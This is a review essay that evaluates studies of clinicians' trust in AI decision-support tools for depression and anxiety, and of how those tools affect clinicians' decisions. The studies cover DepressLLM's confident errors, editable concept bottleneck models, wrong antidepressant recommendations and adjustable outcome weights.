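In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed clinical psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The clinic's pilot model uses patients' questionnaires to estimate whether treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia suits them. The psychologists described their thoughts as they ran it on synthetic patient records.

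The explanation included "pseudo-sumscores", totals in the familiar style of a clinical questionnaire. The psychologists found these easier to interpret, and they also valued seeing the evidence for and against each prediction. Plots of the model's uncertainty matched their expectation that some cases are ambiguous. But the psychologists would trust the model only for low-risk uses, such as screening before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. They also wanted continuing data on its performance.

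This design works well for finding out what clinicians look for and why they hesitate. Kelly and colleagues wanted to understand how trust forms, so they didn't score the psychologists' interpretations as right or wrong. Clinicians can also trust a tool because it agrees with them. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025) describes doctors who felt comfortable with a psychiatric decision tool because they were "never surprised" by its recommendations. Their comfort gives little indication of how they would respond to a bad recommendation.

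### Psychiatrists reading DepressLLM's errors

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DepressLLM*, asked psychiatrists to look at a model's apparent mistakes. They had fine-tuned language models to predict PHQ-9 scores from transcripts in which people describe one happy memory and one painful one. The model assigns a probability $p(s)$ to each possible score $s$ from 0 to 27. For a cut-off of 5, the probability of depression and the model's confidence are

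$$P=\sum_{s=5}^{27}p(s),\qquad \text{confidence}=2\,|P-0.5|$$

Confidence of at least 0.95 requires a probability of at least 0.975 or at most 0.025. The version that also writes explanations made 16 errors at this level of confidence, measured against the participants' PHQ-9 answers. Two psychiatrists, both co-authors of the paper, independently reviewed those cases.

In 12 of the 16 cases, both psychiatrists agreed with the model rather than the questionnaire. They considered ten of these people depressed and two not depressed. In the other four cases, only one psychiatrist agreed with the model. The psychiatrists suggested that some participants had little awareness of their own mood, or that bodily complaints had affected their questionnaire scores.

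Moon and colleagues take this as a sign that confident predictions may sometimes reflect clinical reality better than the PHQ-9. The review offers only limited support for that. The psychiatrists judged from the same narratives as the model and did not interview the participants. Participants had been asked for a painful memory, which could be decades old, whereas the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks. One woman spoke about her son, who had died fifteen years earlier. She scored 2 on the PHQ-9, and the model predicted 10. Both psychiatrists judged her depressed, but they added that anyone would use distressing words about such a loss and that the model had given those words too much weight.

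The psychiatrists had similar reservations in eight of the 12 cases where they agreed with the model. In some, the model had confused past distress with current mood, and in others the narrative contained too little information to justify the model's high confidence. This is useful evidence about error detection, since clinicians could find faults in the model's reasoning even when they accepted its conclusion.

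The review covered only confident predictions that disagreed with the PHQ-9, so it could not reveal cases where a confident prediction matched the questionnaire but a psychiatrist would reject it. The psychiatrists could also see the model's answer when they assessed the cases, which may have influenced their judgment. Asking other psychiatrists to judge the same people from a clinical interview, without seeing the model's answer, would be a better test of whether the predictions were right.

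Even the explanations that the two psychiatrists found appropriate cannot have influenced the scores, because the model writes each score first.

### Correcting a bottleneck model

The psychiatrists could only comment on DepressLLM, but users of a concept bottleneck model can also make corrections. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people make better decisions. The tasks were not psychiatric, and the participants were members of the public rather than clinicians. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and analyzed data from 705 of them.

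One group of participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using a model with six concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The other distinguished two species of sparrow with the help of visible features such as a striped chest. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight. Within each task, chance assigned people to one of four kinds of support:

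| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people who saw the concepts were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the label, whether or not they could change the concepts. In the sparrow task, however, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people with no support.

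When the model mislabeled an email, people who saw fixed concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The concepts seem to have given them a reason to reject the wrong label. The experiment found no significant difference when the model mislabeled a sparrow.

People who could edit the concepts left most errors uncorrected. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts in emails and 33% of those in sparrow pictures, along with 9% and 5% of the correct ones. About a third of these people never changed anything. After excluding them, Bogani and colleagues found that the rest classified 86% of the sparrows correctly, significantly more than the 79% with labels alone. Their conclusion that interaction can improve on a model without explanations depends heavily on this result. However, the exclusion undoes the random assignment, because people who bother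 to edit may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it fully explains the higher accuracy, since the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

Psychiatric screening is probably more like the email task than the sparrow task. Clinicians already know the task, and deciding whether a remark shows loss of interest takes more judgment than deciding whether a bird has a striped chest. Editing the email concepts did not improve accuracy, so an editable symptom score might not help much either. But clinicians may edit more often and more accurately than people recruited online. Bogani and colleagues describe an earlier study by Furby and colleagues, in which people with expertise in dermatology used a bottleneck model on medical images. Every expert in that study could edit the concepts, so it can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of the model's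 advice.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

The most direct evidence on psychiatric clinicians' decisions comes from an older study, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021). It asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommended drug. The researchers invented the recommendations and made a third of them wrong.

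Five experienced psychopharmacologists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 on this scale without advice and 0.356 with it. Always accepting the recommendation would have given an average of 0.667. Right recommendations raised the clinicians' average to 0.384, which was not a significant change, while wrong ones lowered it significantly, to 0.299.

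Some recommendations came with an explanation. One kind listed four details from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model. Another gave prescribing rules, such as favoring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. A placebo explanation stated only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnostic codes.

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice | Helpfulness of wrong advice (1 to 5) |
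|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 3.38 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 3.36 |
| Details from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 | 3.48 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 3.36 |

The score was lowest when wrong advice was explained with details from the patient's history, significantly below the 0.357 without any advice. But it was not significantly different from the 0.298 for wrong advice without an explanation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for Jacobs and colleagues' conclusion that explanations can make over-reliance worse, though that may be true. It better supports their other conclusion, that explanations did not solve the problem of wrong advice.

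Clinicians' ratings of the advice were also a poor guide to their decisions in the experiment. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how helpful they found the advice or how confident they felt. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more useful, yet chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians with no such familiarity.

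Because the researchers controlled the errors, this design can show how wrong advice affects a decision, which ratings cannot. But "accuracy" here means agreement with five experts from one region of the United States, and no patient took any of the drugs. The researchers said each recommendation came from a different model, so the clinicians couldn't learn from experience how far to trust any one model. No real model produced the explanations, so the results concern how people respond to explanations, faithful or not.

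Research outside psychiatry is also mixed. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (2024) cites one finding that explanations make people accept advice whether or not it is correct, and another that explanations can reduce over-reliance in some situations. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) also warns against the opposite mistake, in which clinicians reject good advice because they distrust algorithms.

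### Control over the weights

In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) gave doctors some control over the advice. In their pilot study, 13 psychiatrists and nine primary care physicians chose antidepressants for three fictional patients before and after using a decision tool. The tool displayed simulated probabilities of remission and of three side effects. For one patient, the chance of remission varied only from 39% to 46% across five drugs, but the risk of weight gain ranged from 1.2% to 50%, so the best choice depends on how much weight gain matters to her.

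One version of the tool showed only the probabilities. A second ranked the drugs with weights that three senior psychiatrists had set for each outcome. A third let the doctors set the weights themselves with sliders, and the ranking changed as they moved them. They rated this version the most useful, at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for the probabilities and 3.41 for the fixed weights.

The doctors changed 33.3% of their initial choices with the sliders, 26.3% with the probabilities and 15.8% with the fixed weights. Given the study's size, these percentages correspond to 6 of 18, 5 of 19 and 3 of 19 choices. The doctors' own reports cannot replace these counts, because 13 of the 22 said they had changed their choice with the sliders. At most ten could have done so, even if the four doctors with no recorded initial choice are added to the six recorded changes. Kleinerman and colleagues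 did not assess whether the new choices were better.

The sliders let doctors state what matters for a patient. They don't let them correct a prediction, such as a 5% risk of weight gain that seems too low for someone who gained weight on a similar drug. Across these studies, only Bogani and colleagues' participants could correct what a model had detected in its input, and they were not clinicians:

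| Study | Participants | What they could change | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and colleagues | 28 clinical experts | nothing; they rated formats | preference and self-reported understanding |
| Kelly and colleagues | clinical psychologists | nothing reported; they tried the model and commented | reasons for trust and hesitation |
| Moon and colleagues | two psychiatrists | nothing; they reviewed confident errors | agreement with the model |
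| Bogani and colleagues | 705 members of the public | the concepts, in one of four groups | accuracy, corrections, confidence and trust |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians | only their own choice of drug | agreement with experts, confidence and perceived helpfulness |
| Kleinerman and colleagues | 22 physicians | the weights of the outcomes | perceived usefulness and changed choices |

### Trials in psychiatric care

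*Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* (Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test a decision tool in actual treatment. The tool helps therapists who deliver online cognitive behavioral therapy for depression and anxiety identify patients at risk of treatment failure, so that they can adjust the therapy. The protocol contains no results, but the trial could show whether such predictions help patients, which studies with fictional cases can't.

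*Precision medicine for depression* (Mulsant, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a decision tree that clinicians have not yet tried. It is for patients who have not responded to an antidepressant after four weeks, and it uses four characteristics, including how much the patient has improved so far and whether the patient has post-traumatic stress disorder. A clinician could follow every branch. Mulsant and colleagues built the tree with data from a randomized trial of 1,944 US veterans, but the trial compared usual care with and without genetic testing, so its randomization doesn't test the tree. They want to validate the tree in other samples first.

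If a decision tool improves treatment, the benefit may come entirely from its predictions. To measure what a symptom-based explanation adds, a trial would have to give both groups of clinicians the same predictions, including some wrong ones, and show the explanation to only one group.
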